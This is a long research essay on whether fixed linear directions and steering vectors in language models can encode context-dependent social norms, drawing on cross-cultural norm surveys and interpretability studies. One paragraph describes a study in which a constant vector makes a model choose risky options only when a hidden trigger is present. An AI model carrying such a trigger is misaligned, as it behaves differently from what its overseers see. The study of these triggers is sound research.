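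Nationality is also only a rough guide to what the model would have to know. The Korean employees' reasons for their wording varied with their experience of other cultures. National differences are easy to exaggerate, too. In *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* (1993), American, Japanese and Korean students all gave direct strategies as their first choice for influencing someone and indirect ones as a last resort. The Japanese and Korean students were less confrontational, but the three groups were more alike than different in how often they used each strategy.

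Even the word "polite" may not mean quite the same thing in two languages. In a study published in 1992 by Sachiko Ide and four colleagues, Americans and Japanese judged various behaviours against a set of adjectives. According to Kato's *Cross-cultural Analysis of the Concept of Politeness*, they concluded that the two groups share a basic notion of politeness but differ over whether "polite" (*teineina* in Japanese) overlaps with "friendly".

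Kato then asked ten American and ten Japanese adults in Tucson, Arizona, to rank seven adjectives by how close they came to "polite" or *teineina*. Four of the Americans ranked "friendly" second or third, while none of the Japanese put it near the top. "Considerate" came first or second for eight Americans and four Japanese. When the participants rated acts instead of adjectives, both groups rated not imposing on a professor as more polite than showing closeness. The Americans were more willing than the Japanese to count closeness as polite, but this falls short of Brown and Levinson's description of the United States as a culture of positive politeness.

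Twenty people, nearly all graduate students at an American university, can't establish much about two countries. If the difference is real, though, it affects how researchers should label their data. A difference-of-means vector built from English examples that Americans call polite and rude would tend to include some friendliness. A vector built the same way with Japanese examples of *teineina* might leave it out. The two vectors could then point in different directions even if the model represented both languages accurately.

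### Fifteen behaviours in ten situations

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a far wider survey than studies of requests, which usually compare a few languages and one kind of act. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, including arguing, kissing, crying, eating and using a mobile phone, in ten situations: at a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a party and the cinema, on a city pavement and on a bus. They rated the 150 combinations, such as singing on a bus, on a six-step scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated a random subset, which gave about 54 ratings per combination in a typical society, though a few averages come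 from very few people.

The main results come from the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose data the researchers collected by a deadline they had committed to in advance. The full sample gave similar results.

Societies largely agree on how the 150 combinations rank. When the researchers ordered them by their worldwide average rating, the ratings within each society rose in much the same order. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, so someone who moves abroad can usually rely on the norms from home to judge whether it is all right to sing in the library.

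The researchers also asked why people object to an act. Some participants chose the main problem a disapproving person would see in it: that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or not sensible. They could also name another problem or answer that nobody would disapprove. For each of the three concerns, the researchers then calculated how much of the variation across the 150 combinations the behaviour alone did not explain. They call this remainder situational dependence.

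| Concern | Example | Situational dependence | Agreement between two groups of societies (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 9% | 0.96 |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% | 0.92 |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 79% | 0.88 |

The last column compares societies that score high on a measure of moral values with those that score low. People in both groups see nearly the same problems in the same acts.

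These percentages suggest that different parts of a norm depend on context to different degrees. A model could judge fairly well whether people will find an act vulgar from the words for the act alone, so a direction for vulgarity could depend very little on context. To judge inconsiderateness, the model would also need to know the situation. Whether laughter disturbs anyone depends on where it happens, so the model would have to combine the act with the place before any direction could represent how inconsiderate the laughter is.

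The 60% and 79% are upper limits on how much of the variation comes from interactions between act and situation, so they do not show how complicated the combination of the two has to be. They also include any general effect of the situation. If a library made almost everything more inconsiderate, for example, a probe could capture that by adding a score for the library to a score for the act. Interactions are effects specific to one combination. Laughing suits a party better than a funeral, while the reverse is true of crying, and adding separate scores for act and situation cannot reproduce both facts.

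Together, the concerns predict the ratings closely. Vulgarity and inconsiderateness account for 72% of the differences between behaviours when ratings are averaged over situations. Inconsiderateness and lack of sense account for 89% of the differences between situations for the same behaviour. Part of this fit comes from how the concerns were scored, because answering that nobody would disapprove lowered all three scores at once. But the fit still suggests that a model would need several considerations to judge appropriateness, even if it then summarised them in a single number.

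### One dimension of values, several kinds of act

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers used nine dilemmas that set harm or unfairness to individuals against duties to a group, authority or tradition. In one, someone must either cause pain to another person or be disloyal to their kin. The researchers scored societies on "individualistic morality", with higher scores for those that favour the individual. Scores range from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

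This one number predicts a society's average permissiveness across all the acts fairly well, with an R² of 0.57, which means that it accounts for 57% of the differences between societies in that average. But its effect also depends on the act. Leaving out the terms for individual participants and for whatever else distinguishes a society, the fitted model comes to

rating ≈ g + m × (0.28 + 0.04V − 0.09I − 0.10J − 0.07N)

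where g is the act's worldwide rating and m is the society's individualistic morality. V and I measure how vulgar and how inconsiderate the behaviour is in general, compared with other behaviours. J and N measure how much more inconsiderate or senseless it is in this particular situation than it usually is.

The terms for vulgarity and inconsiderateness have opposite signs, but both adjust a general tendency towards permissiveness. Each extra unit of m raises the rating by 0.32 when V is 1 and the other terms are 0, but by only 0.09 when I and J are both 1. More individualistic societies are therefore still slightly more tolerant of a moderately inconsiderate act. They are stricter only when the act is inconsiderate enough, for example when I and J are both 2 and the bracket comes to −0.10.

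These adjustments are enough to change the order of two acts. The worldwide ratings in this table are invented, and the changes follow from the fitted coefficients:

| Act | Worldwide rating | Rating where m = −1 | Rating where m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar (V = 1) | −0.50 | −0.82 | −0.18 |
| Inconsiderate (I = J = 1) | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.31 |

The vulgar act is rated worse than the other act in the first society but better in the second. Adding the same amount to every rating in a society can make it stricter or more lenient, but cannot reverse the order of the two acts. Reversing the order requires multiplying the society's effect by some property of the act.

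In the survey, a single dimension of values describes much of how societies differ. But the results undermine the idea that a model could represent a society's norms as worldwide norms plus a fixed amount of permissiveness. A single direction could still represent the final verdict if earlier layers had worked out how strongly that society objects to that kind of act. Because societies agree on most of the ranking, the order should reverse only between acts with similar ratings, and a test that samples acts at random could easily miss these reversals.

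When the researchers controlled for how common people thought each act was, the coefficient for lacking sense fell almost to zero, while the effects of vulgarity and inconsiderateness mostly remained. People in individualistic societies seem to treat rarity itself as a reason to disapprove.

The same dimension works less well for changes over time. An earlier survey by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, run from 2000 to 2003, covered twelve of the same behaviours and 22 of the societies in the main sample. The researchers on the newer study expected the world to have become more individualistic, so they predicted that norms would loosen overall, and especially for vulgar acts. Norms did loosen overall, but only by 0.03 points on the five-point range, and they became stricter for vulgar behaviour. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points, while the average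 rating for flirting fell by 0.34. The researchers suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, whereas they used to object to it as impure. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A formula fitted to differences between societies today may not predict how those societies will change.

The participants were not representative of their countries. At least 55% were students, and their average age was 27. However, the survey's measures of religious belief and of attitudes to matters such as divorce correlate well with those from representative surveys (0.81 and 0.72, respectively), so the differences between societies are less likely to be due to who took part. The nine dilemmas did not work in exactly the same way everywhere, so small differences between societies' scores mean little.

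### Models' estimates of the same norms

Language models estimate everyday norms in the United States better than most Americans do. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios (37 behaviours in 15 situations) that 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9. They asked GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate each scenario's average rating. The estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in the true averages. Even when rounded to whole numbers, every model's estimates were closer to the averages than those of at least 96% of the participants.

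The comparison favoured the models, since they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own opinions. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which 320 people also estimated the averages, and the six models still clearly beat the average person. Combining several models' estimates helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes, but combining the estimates of people, whose mistakes differed, helped a great deal.

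Some of the shared mistakes look like failures to combine an act with its setting. Americans rated reading in church 6.43 out of 9 and reading on a downtown pavement 4.45, presumably because people in church read hymns and prayers. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for the church and 7.64 for the pavement. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also got the order wrong, while GPT-5 got it right. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, although Americans gave it 4. Strimling and colleagues point out that mumbling is usually a fault but is considerate during a film, and the models seem to have rated it as a fault there too. A system that scored the act and the place separately and added the results would probably make errors of this kind, though outputs alone can't show that the models did so.

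Differences between societies are much harder for models to estimate. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate the average rating of each of the 150 combinations in each of the Global Study's 90 societies, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Differences between societies, as a share of their measured size | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
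|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The correlation within a society measures how well a model ranks acts and settings in one country, such as whether it rates talking in a park as more acceptable than shouting at a funeral in Japan. The correlation across societies measures how well it predicts differences between countries, such as where people mind singing on a bus more. A model that ignored the country and always gave the worldwide average would do very well on the first measure, because societies share most of the ranking, but it would capture none of the differences tested by the second. Researchers who test a probe for appropriateness have the same problem. If they mix many acts and many countries, the probe can score highly by picking up the worldwide ranking.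 To find out whether it responds to culture, they have to keep the act fixed and change the society.

Noise in the survey explains only a little of the shortfall. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, the models' differences between societies were 47% to 54% of the measured size, and the correlations across societies were 0.26 to 0.40. Within each society, the models' ratings varied more than the participants' did, so the shortfall does not come from the models avoiding extreme numbers.

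The models did better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, accuracy was higher for behaviours that people considered more vulgar, a prediction the researchers had registered before they queried the last three models. They suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, giving the models more to learn from. Vulgarity is also the concern that depends least on the situation, so the models predict cultural differences best where they need the least other context. With only 15 behaviours, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

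In a test with 16 societies, asking in the local language raised the correlations across societies by between 0.04 and 0.12. It also made the estimated differences larger, though still smaller than the measured ones. However, the larger differences did not always correspond to measured ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good check because participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries' norms, in English or in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. The ratings given without a named society were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers.

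Eriksson and colleagues can't rule out that the models encode more about norms than their estimates show. The prompts may have failed to draw this information out, or the models may be bad at turning it into numbers. In either case, a probe might find information about a society's norms in the activations that is missing from the estimates. The survey's unrepresentative samples could also have lowered the correlations, but probably not by much. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' own ratings, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

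### What the averages leave out

An average rating doesn't show disagreement, so the argument over the waiter and the fork would look like mild indifference. A society where everyone considers an act neither good nor bad gets the same score, zero, as one where half the people consider it extremely appropriate and half consider it extremely inappropriate. The second society has no agreed norm for a direction to encode, and a model that predicts zero for it would match the average while misjudging what nearly everyone there thinks.

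The ratings also don't show what happens to people who break a norm, which is central to how Leibo and colleagues define norms. Two societies could give arguing on a bus the same low score even if passengers would look away in one and tell the offender to stop in the other. The Global Study included some questions about enforcement, but the 2025 analysis leaves them out.

A more serious gap for the friend and the client is that the 150 combinations specify what someone does and where, but not to whom or in what words. "Arguing at the workplace" covers both two old colleagues bickering over a football match and a trainee contradicting the director in front of a customer. "Talking" covers anything anyone might say. The survey included five contexts that described the person acting or the bystanders, such as the person's gender, but the researchers set these aside for a later paper. They also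 note that concerns about authority and loyalty, which they did not measure, are bound to matter in hierarchies. Participants had to imagine the relationship, and they may have imagined different ones. To test whether a direction tracks appropriateness between particular people, a study would have to state the relationship and vary it while keeping the act and the place the same.

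## What a fixed direction can and cannot encode

The variation in norms across situations and societies suggests a simple argument against fixed directions:

1. Whether an utterance is appropriate depends on its context.
2. A fixed direction means the same thing in every context.
3. Therefore, no fixed direction encodes appropriateness.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second is the weak one, because it could mean two different things.

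The same words can get different readings from a fixed direction, because the activation it is applied to already reflects the context. If "fixed" means that the same words always get the same reading, the argument that a fixed direction cannot capture context-dependent norms is valid, but its premise is false.

"Fixed" could also mean that the direction always stands for the same property. That may well be true, but it wouldn't prevent the direction from capturing a context-dependent norm. "Fits this listener" is one property, yet the same words can have it in one context and lack it in another. Similarly, "taller than the person next to you" has the same meaning everywhere, but whether someone satisfies it depends on who is next to them. Braun calls a direction universal if the same vector represents a feature in every context. This definition requires the vector to stay constant but allows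 the readings along it to vary.

A standard transformer almost never discards the context completely before a probe reads its activations, so a defender of the argument can't rely on the context being entirely lost. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if such a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability one. The proof relies on the activations being a very smooth function of the weights. For any two prompts, either they give the same activation at every setting of the weights, or the settings where they do so have zero volume. Constructing one setting that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility, and training can't move the weights into a region of zero volume. The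 researchers also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

The theorem guarantees a difference, but the difference could be tiny or hard to use. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt needs the activations at every position and tries candidate tokens one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a single right answer exists from how hard it is to compute. The activations therefore contain the context, but it is still an open question whether the model has combined it with the wording in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

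### Title or first name

Suppose that a message addresses its reader either by title and surname, "Dear Dr Okafor" (f = +1), or by first name, "Dear Ngozi" (f = −1). The reader is either a senior client (c = +1) or a friend (c = −1). Let the appropriateness of the greeting be

A = 0.25 + 0.25f − 0.25c + 1.75fc

which gives these values:

| | Senior client (c = +1) | Friend (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
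| Title and surname (f = +1) | 2 | −1 |
| First name (f = −1) | −2 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, being too familiar with the client is a slightly worse mistake than being too stiff with the friend.

When all four combinations are equally common, each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance of A. The separate effects of f and c contribute 0.0625 each, together about 4% of the variance, and the interaction contributes 3.0625, about 96%. The best prediction from a weighted sum of f and c is 0.25 + 0.25f − 0.25c. This prediction is highest, at 0.75, for the friend who gets a title.

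No other weights can sort the messages correctly. Suppose that some score af + bc + d were positive for both appropriate messages and negative for both inappropriate ones. The scores of the appropriate messages, a + b + d and −a − b + d, add up to 2d, so 2d would have to be positive. The scores of the inappropriate messages also add up to 2d, so it would have to be negative too, which is impossible. A threshold can still get three of the four right, for example by rejecting only the message that uses the client's first name, so 75% accuracy is possible without any access to the interaction.

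*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from activations, contains a general theorem about such cases. It covers every convex loss, a class of penalties for wrong predictions that includes the one researchers normally use to fit probes. Under any of these, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average activation. If the activation held only f and c, both the appropriate and the inappropriate messages would average (0, 0). The difference-of-means vector would be zero, and a probe fitted in the usual way would learn nothing. (Accuracy is not a convex loss, which is why a well-placed threshold can still reach 75%.)

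A failure of this kind on pooled data doesn't mean that the information is missing. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the *LEACE* method to representations of chest X-rays to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. On the pooled data, trying to detect the tubes worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In the greeting example, f perfectly separates good from bad greetings among clients, and does the same among friends with the sign reversed. A researcher should therefore check each relationship separately, but use the same probe for both, because a new probe for each relationship would only have to detect titles.

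### How a layer can combine wording and listener

Now suppose the activation has a third entry, fc. Then the same direction, w = (0.25, −0.25, 1.75), with an offset of 0.25, gives A exactly in all four cases, for both the client and the friend.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the third entry, fc. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU(f + c) is 2 for a title to a client and 0 in the other three cases, and ReLU(−f − c) is 2 for a first name to a friend and 0 otherwise. Adding the two outputs and subtracting 1 gives fc. In a transformer, attention could bring the wording and the listener's identity together at one token, and the feed-forward network that follows could do this calculation and store the result along a fixed direction.

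The Othello model does something very similar. If the two colours are written as +1 and −1, multiplying a stone's colour by the colour of the player to move gives +1 when the stone belongs to that player, so "my stone" has the same structure as "fits this listener". The same black stone is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and the probes for "my stone" showed that fixed directions can follow the change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that, before researchers tried these labels, the failure of simple linear probes had left room for the sceptical view that the model didn't represent the board at all. Othello has exact rules, though, and the example shows only that training can produce such a direction.

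*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from a language model's activation at the final full stop. The paper explains this with a scheme that multiplies each entry of a word's vector by each entry of its role's vector, then adds up the results across the sentence. Because these products are already in the activation, the same probe can identify "client" as the subject of "the client thanked the lawyer" and "lawyer" as the subject of "the lawyer thanked the client".

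Models may even compute such products for no apparent reason. The blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether exactly one of two unrelated features was present, such as an opening "Alice:" and the word "not". This "exclusive or" is the same product with its sign reversed. Two commenters on the post found weaker evidence. One, using a different model and data, got above 90% accuracy on the separate features but no more than 75% on the combination, which a probe can reach without the product. The other found that probes on a very small model exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

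One explanation in that discussion is interference. If a model computes one feature slightly differently whenever the other is present, a probe can detect the combination from that difference. A probe could therefore detect whether a title fits the listener even if the model never uses that information. A sensible control would be to also probe for an arbitrary combination, such as a title and a mention of Tuesday. If that combination were just as easy to detect, success with titles and listeners would be weak evidence that the model represents a norm.

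The training data can also make a norm indistinguishable from a form. If every message in the data goes to a client, then f and fc are identical. A probe that weights them equally computes 0.5f + 0.5fc, which gives the right answer for every client and zero for every friend. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading the "exclusive or" required larger weights than reading a basic feature. Standard ways of fitting a probe penalise large weights, so the probe would probably rely more on the basic feature, which here is the title. It would then be wrong about every message to a friend.

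### Planes, curves and flexible probes

If a model stores f and c along two directions but never multiplies them, the plane through those directions contains both values needed to judge the greeting, but no single direction in it gives the judgement. Saying that the plane "encodes the norm" is a much weaker claim than saying that a direction does, since whoever reads the two values still has to know how to combine them.

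The same issue arises for norms that are a matter of degree. In the notation used earlier for politeness theory, F is the amount of softening in the wording and W is the amount that the occasion calls for. A simple score for how well they match is

−(F − W)² = −F² + 2FW − W²

which peaks when F equals W and falls off on both sides. It also contains the product FW. A linear probe could therefore pick out "just right", which it can't do from F and W alone, if an earlier layer had computed the product and the squares.

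A model might also arrange a feature along a curve. Suppose that casual, polite and deferential verb forms sit at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear probe can still read the level of politeness from the first coordinate, which puts the forms in the right order. But steering halfway from casual to deferential in a straight line leads to (0, 0), which matches none of these forms. Steering along a direction can therefore fail even when a probe can read the feature from it. A circle, like the one researchers found for the days of the week, is also hard to read, because no single projection can keep all seven days in order with Sunday next to Monday.

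A more flexible probe, such as a network with two neurons, could compute fc from f and c. But then the probe would contain the norm, and the model would have supplied only the title and the listener. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that complex probes may be more accurate but risk finding features that the model doesn't use.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved an extreme version of this objection. It examined a method in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables onto parts of a network's activations, and checks whether swapping those parts changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached a perfect score on language models with random weights,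 even though those models couldn't do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence.

One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. Their theorem answers the objection that the context is missing from the activations, but it also weakens the case for flexible probes. If an activation identifies the whole text, a powerful enough probe can extract anything that follows from the text, including a norm the model has never learned.

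A linear probe can't multiply, so if it reads fc from messages in all four combinations, the network must have already multiplied f and c. The next layer also has to work with linear readings, because, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out, a layer's neurons begin as a set of linear probes. However, a model could take f and c from the activation and act on their combination later without storing fc where the researcher looked, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the model doesn't use the norm. One compromise is to report how complex a probe has to be to read fc. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as a language model trained. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the success is due to the probe.

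### Adding a vector to both messages

Pushing the model towards formality changes f from −1 to +1, which changes the appropriateness of the greeting by 0.5 + 3.5c. The greeting to the client improves by 4, from −2 to 2, and the greeting to the friend gets worse by 3, from 2 to −1. With equal numbers of clients and friends, the average gain is 0.5, which would look like a modest success in a study that reported only the average. Changing the strength α wouldn't help, because the two messages need changes in opposite directions. Braun reviews evidence that steering vectors in real models also often help on average but backfire on individual examples.

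One could instead try to steer along fc. With the three-entry activation, the appropriate greeting minus the inappropriate one is (2, 0, 2) for the client and (−2, 0, 2) for the friend. Their average is (0, 0, 2), so the difference of means isolates the judgement, but each difference is at 45 degrees to that average. In Braun's tests of 36 behaviours in a Llama model, steering was more reliable when the individual differences were more closely aligned with their average.

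Adding a fixed vector can also produce a combination that no real message has. Suppose the model is about to use the client's first name, so that its activation is (−1, 1, −1). Adding (0, 0, 2) gives (−1, 1, 1), which stands for a first name, a client and a good fit. The later layers might respond by switching to the title, or they might treat the first name as acceptable. In the second case, the vector would make the model more likely to rate the first name as appropriate, but no more likely to use the title.

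This difficulty doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Nguyen and Leng describe an earlier formal framework in which a steering direction should change one concept without affecting any other concept that can vary independently of it. Wording and listener together determine whether a greeting is appropriate, so appropriateness can't vary independently of the two. A vector can therefore make a greeting more appropriate only by changing the wording or the model's representation of who the listener is. Reading appropriateness from an activation doesn't face this constraint, because it leaves the activation unchanged.

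The gap between decoding and use also appears in other settings. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that errors by medical language models could be decoded but not corrected by fixed linear steering. It also cites work on agents that use software tools, where a probe separated the cases almost perfectly but the model still failed to act.

### A vector that leaves the content to the context

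A vector that means "do what fits here" would have to produce a title for the client and a first name for the friend. Whether a single vector can do this depends on what happens after the addition. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the final step, from activations to scores for each possible word, as roughly linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The vector's own contribution, C(d), is the same for every h. If it raises the score of "Dr" when the listener is the client, it raises that score by about as much when the listener is the friend. A vector that acts only through this final step can therefore raise a form's score, but it can't adapt the form to the listener.

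Attention can make the effect of a fixed vector v depend on context. At each token, the model computes a query q from the activation and compares it with a key k computed from each earlier token. The score q·k determines how much the model copies from that earlier token. Adding v to the activation changes the score by roughly (W_Q v)·k, where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries, so the change depends on what the earlier token was. A fixed vector could therefore make the model attend to whatever the prompt contains about the reader, copying from "client" in one prompt and "friend" in another.

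Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a constant vector can produce behaviour that varies with context. They trained one vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones when it didn't. They added the vector at the last token every time, with or without the trigger. The model almost always behaved correctly on new examples of the same type. The trigger stopped working when they restored the queries at the last token to their values without the vector, which suggests that attention is the mechanism, though they call this evidence preliminary. The success was also narrow, because the same vector did badly when they tested whether the model could report that it had a trigger.

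Function vectors are closer to a context-dependent instruction, because each specifies a task whose answer depends on the prompt. A function vector is the model's mean activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, minus its mean activation on prompts without examples. Adding the antonym vector after "hot" should make the model output "cold", and adding it after "big" should make it output "small".

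Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. With the best layer and strength for each task, accuracy was 82% to 98% for past tenses and 85% to 100% for plurals. For the strongest tasks, a vector built from one phrasing of the prompt lost less than ten percentage points of accuracy when used with another. Passing the vectors through the model's output step produced incoherent lists of words, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation and leave the answer to the model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found something similar with a vector that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning. The vector made the model write "Wait" more often, although passing it through the output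 step did not favour such words.

These results seem to conflict with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which compared 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked best where the concept was already readable through the output step. Nadaf found 10 cases out of 72 where steering worked although the correct answer wasn't readable in that way at any layer, and only 3 where the answer was readable but steering failed. Both findings may hold because the vectors work in different ways. Nadaf's worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, so the many layers in between could turn an instruction into an answer. Reading through the output step also misses some answers that a trained probe can find. Nadaf's small non-linear probes recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases.

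So a fixed vector could improve both greetings, much as a vector for culture might localise an answer to whatever country the prompt implies. But its effect would depend on what the model already knows. Nadaf found that vectors worked best on tasks the model could partly do without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that they redirect an existing ability. If a model has never learned how people address senior clients in a particular country, it has no knowledge to use when a vector steers it towards what fits there.

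### Four claims and how to test them

"This direction encodes a norm" could mean that the direction encodes a form, a contextual factor, the resulting judgement, or the rule that produces the judgement. Each claim needs different evidence. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a useful sequence of three tests. It first fits a probe and tests it on similar data, then changes the inputs that the property depends on and tests the same probe without retraining, and finally shifts the activation along the probe's direction to see whether behaviour changes. For greetings, the second test would replace the client with a friend and keep the wording the same.

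| Claim about the direction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes a form, such as a title (f) | The reading follows the wording and stays the same when only the listener changes | The reading for the same wording changes with the listener |
| It encodes a contextual factor, such as a senior client (c) | The reading follows the listener whatever the wording, and changing it changes which greeting the model prefers | The reading follows titles or other polite wording |
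| It encodes the judgement that the greeting fits (fc) | Changing either the wording or the listener reverses the reading, and changing both restores it, including for relationships that the probe has not seen | The reading responds to only one of the two, or accuracy stays at or below 75% in a balanced test |
| It encodes the rule itself | Adding the vector gives the model a norm that it could not otherwise apply, with the right verdict in all four cases | The vector works only in models whose later layers can already apply the norm |

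Steering provides a separate test of the first and third claims. Adding a vector for form should make both greetings more formal, which would support the claim about form even though the friend's greeting gets worse. To test the claim about judgement, a researcher would have to check what the model accepts as well as what it writes, because the vector might only have made the model more lenient.

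Moral philosophers also distinguish between a single factor and an overall judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, W. D. Ross thought that general principles hold for individual considerations, such as having made a promise, but not for what someone should do all things considered. Some later particularists doubt even the principles for individual considerations. Titles support their doubt, because a title counts in favour of the greeting to the client and against the greeting to the friend. Even if particularists are right about titles, a fixed direction can still represent whether a greeting fits its listener if the model has already weighed the considerations.

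The fourth claim is the least plausible. A rule assigns a value to every combination of wording and listener, while a projection gives one number for the message at hand. In the example, the rule lies in the weights of the two neurons that compute fc. Replacing f + c with f − c in the first neuron, and −f − c with −f + c in the second, changes the output to −fc. First names then suit clients and titles suit friends, although the directions for f and c haven't changed. An experimenter could look for this in a real model by editing the weights that combine wording and listener, then checking whether the verdicts change while both factors remain readable.

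A direction could still select a rule. Suppose a model has learned that clients expect titles at some firms and everyone uses first names at others, and that one direction separates the two kinds of firm. Moving an activation along that direction could reverse the model's judgment of "Dear Ngozi" for every client at once. The direction would encode only the kind of firm, which is another contextual factor. The weights would still contain the rule for each kind of firm, even though the reversal would make it look as though the direction did.

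## Reading honorifics and moral judgements from a single direction

Researchers looked for a direction that separates right from wrong several years before anyone probed a model for Japanese honorifics. Moral judgements, like honorifics, depend on context. For example, "killing time" and "killing people" share a verb, so a direction that encodes only the verb will misclassify one of them.

### A moral direction in BERT

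Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, searched for such a direction in a version of BERT, an early transformer, that had been further trained to represent whole sentences. They put 54 verbs, from "murder" through "dream" to "congratulate", into ten questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and "Is it polite to [verb]?", and averaged the ten resulting vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most. A phrase's moral score is its projection onto that direction, rescaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

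The analysis needs no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the same information. Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that earlier work had found to be clearly positive or negative, and added neutral ones. The main direction accounted for about 26% of the variance among these verbs. With verbs picked at random, it accounted for about 15% on average, and its scores matched human judgements moderately or not at all. BERT does have a direction for approval, but finding it this way requires some prior idea of which verbs people approve of.

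As a test of the scores, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people online answered yes or no to 117 moral questions, most of which added some context to a verb. BERT's scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. All the scores in this selection run from −1 to 1.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
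| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction came from bare verbs, yet it gives "killing" and "killing time" opposite signs, so a fixed direction's readings can change with context. BERT also made errors. Its score for having a gun dropped when the owner wanted it for self-defence, although both groups of people were more lenient in that case. It also scored helping old people well below helping in general.

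A harder test used 966 pairs of sentences in which a small edit reverses the moral judgement, such as shooting at a person instead of a paper target. The direction identified the better sentence in 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. However, some pairs can be solved from a single word. In one pair about someone who had to hide, only the bad version mentions cheating.

Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator, by removing candidate next words that would bring the text's score below a threshold. The share of prompts that led to at least one very toxic continuation fell from 9.8% to 1.2%. The direction is useful as a monitor, but the result isn't evidence that BERT or GPT-2 uses it to form judgements.

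### The same test in five languages

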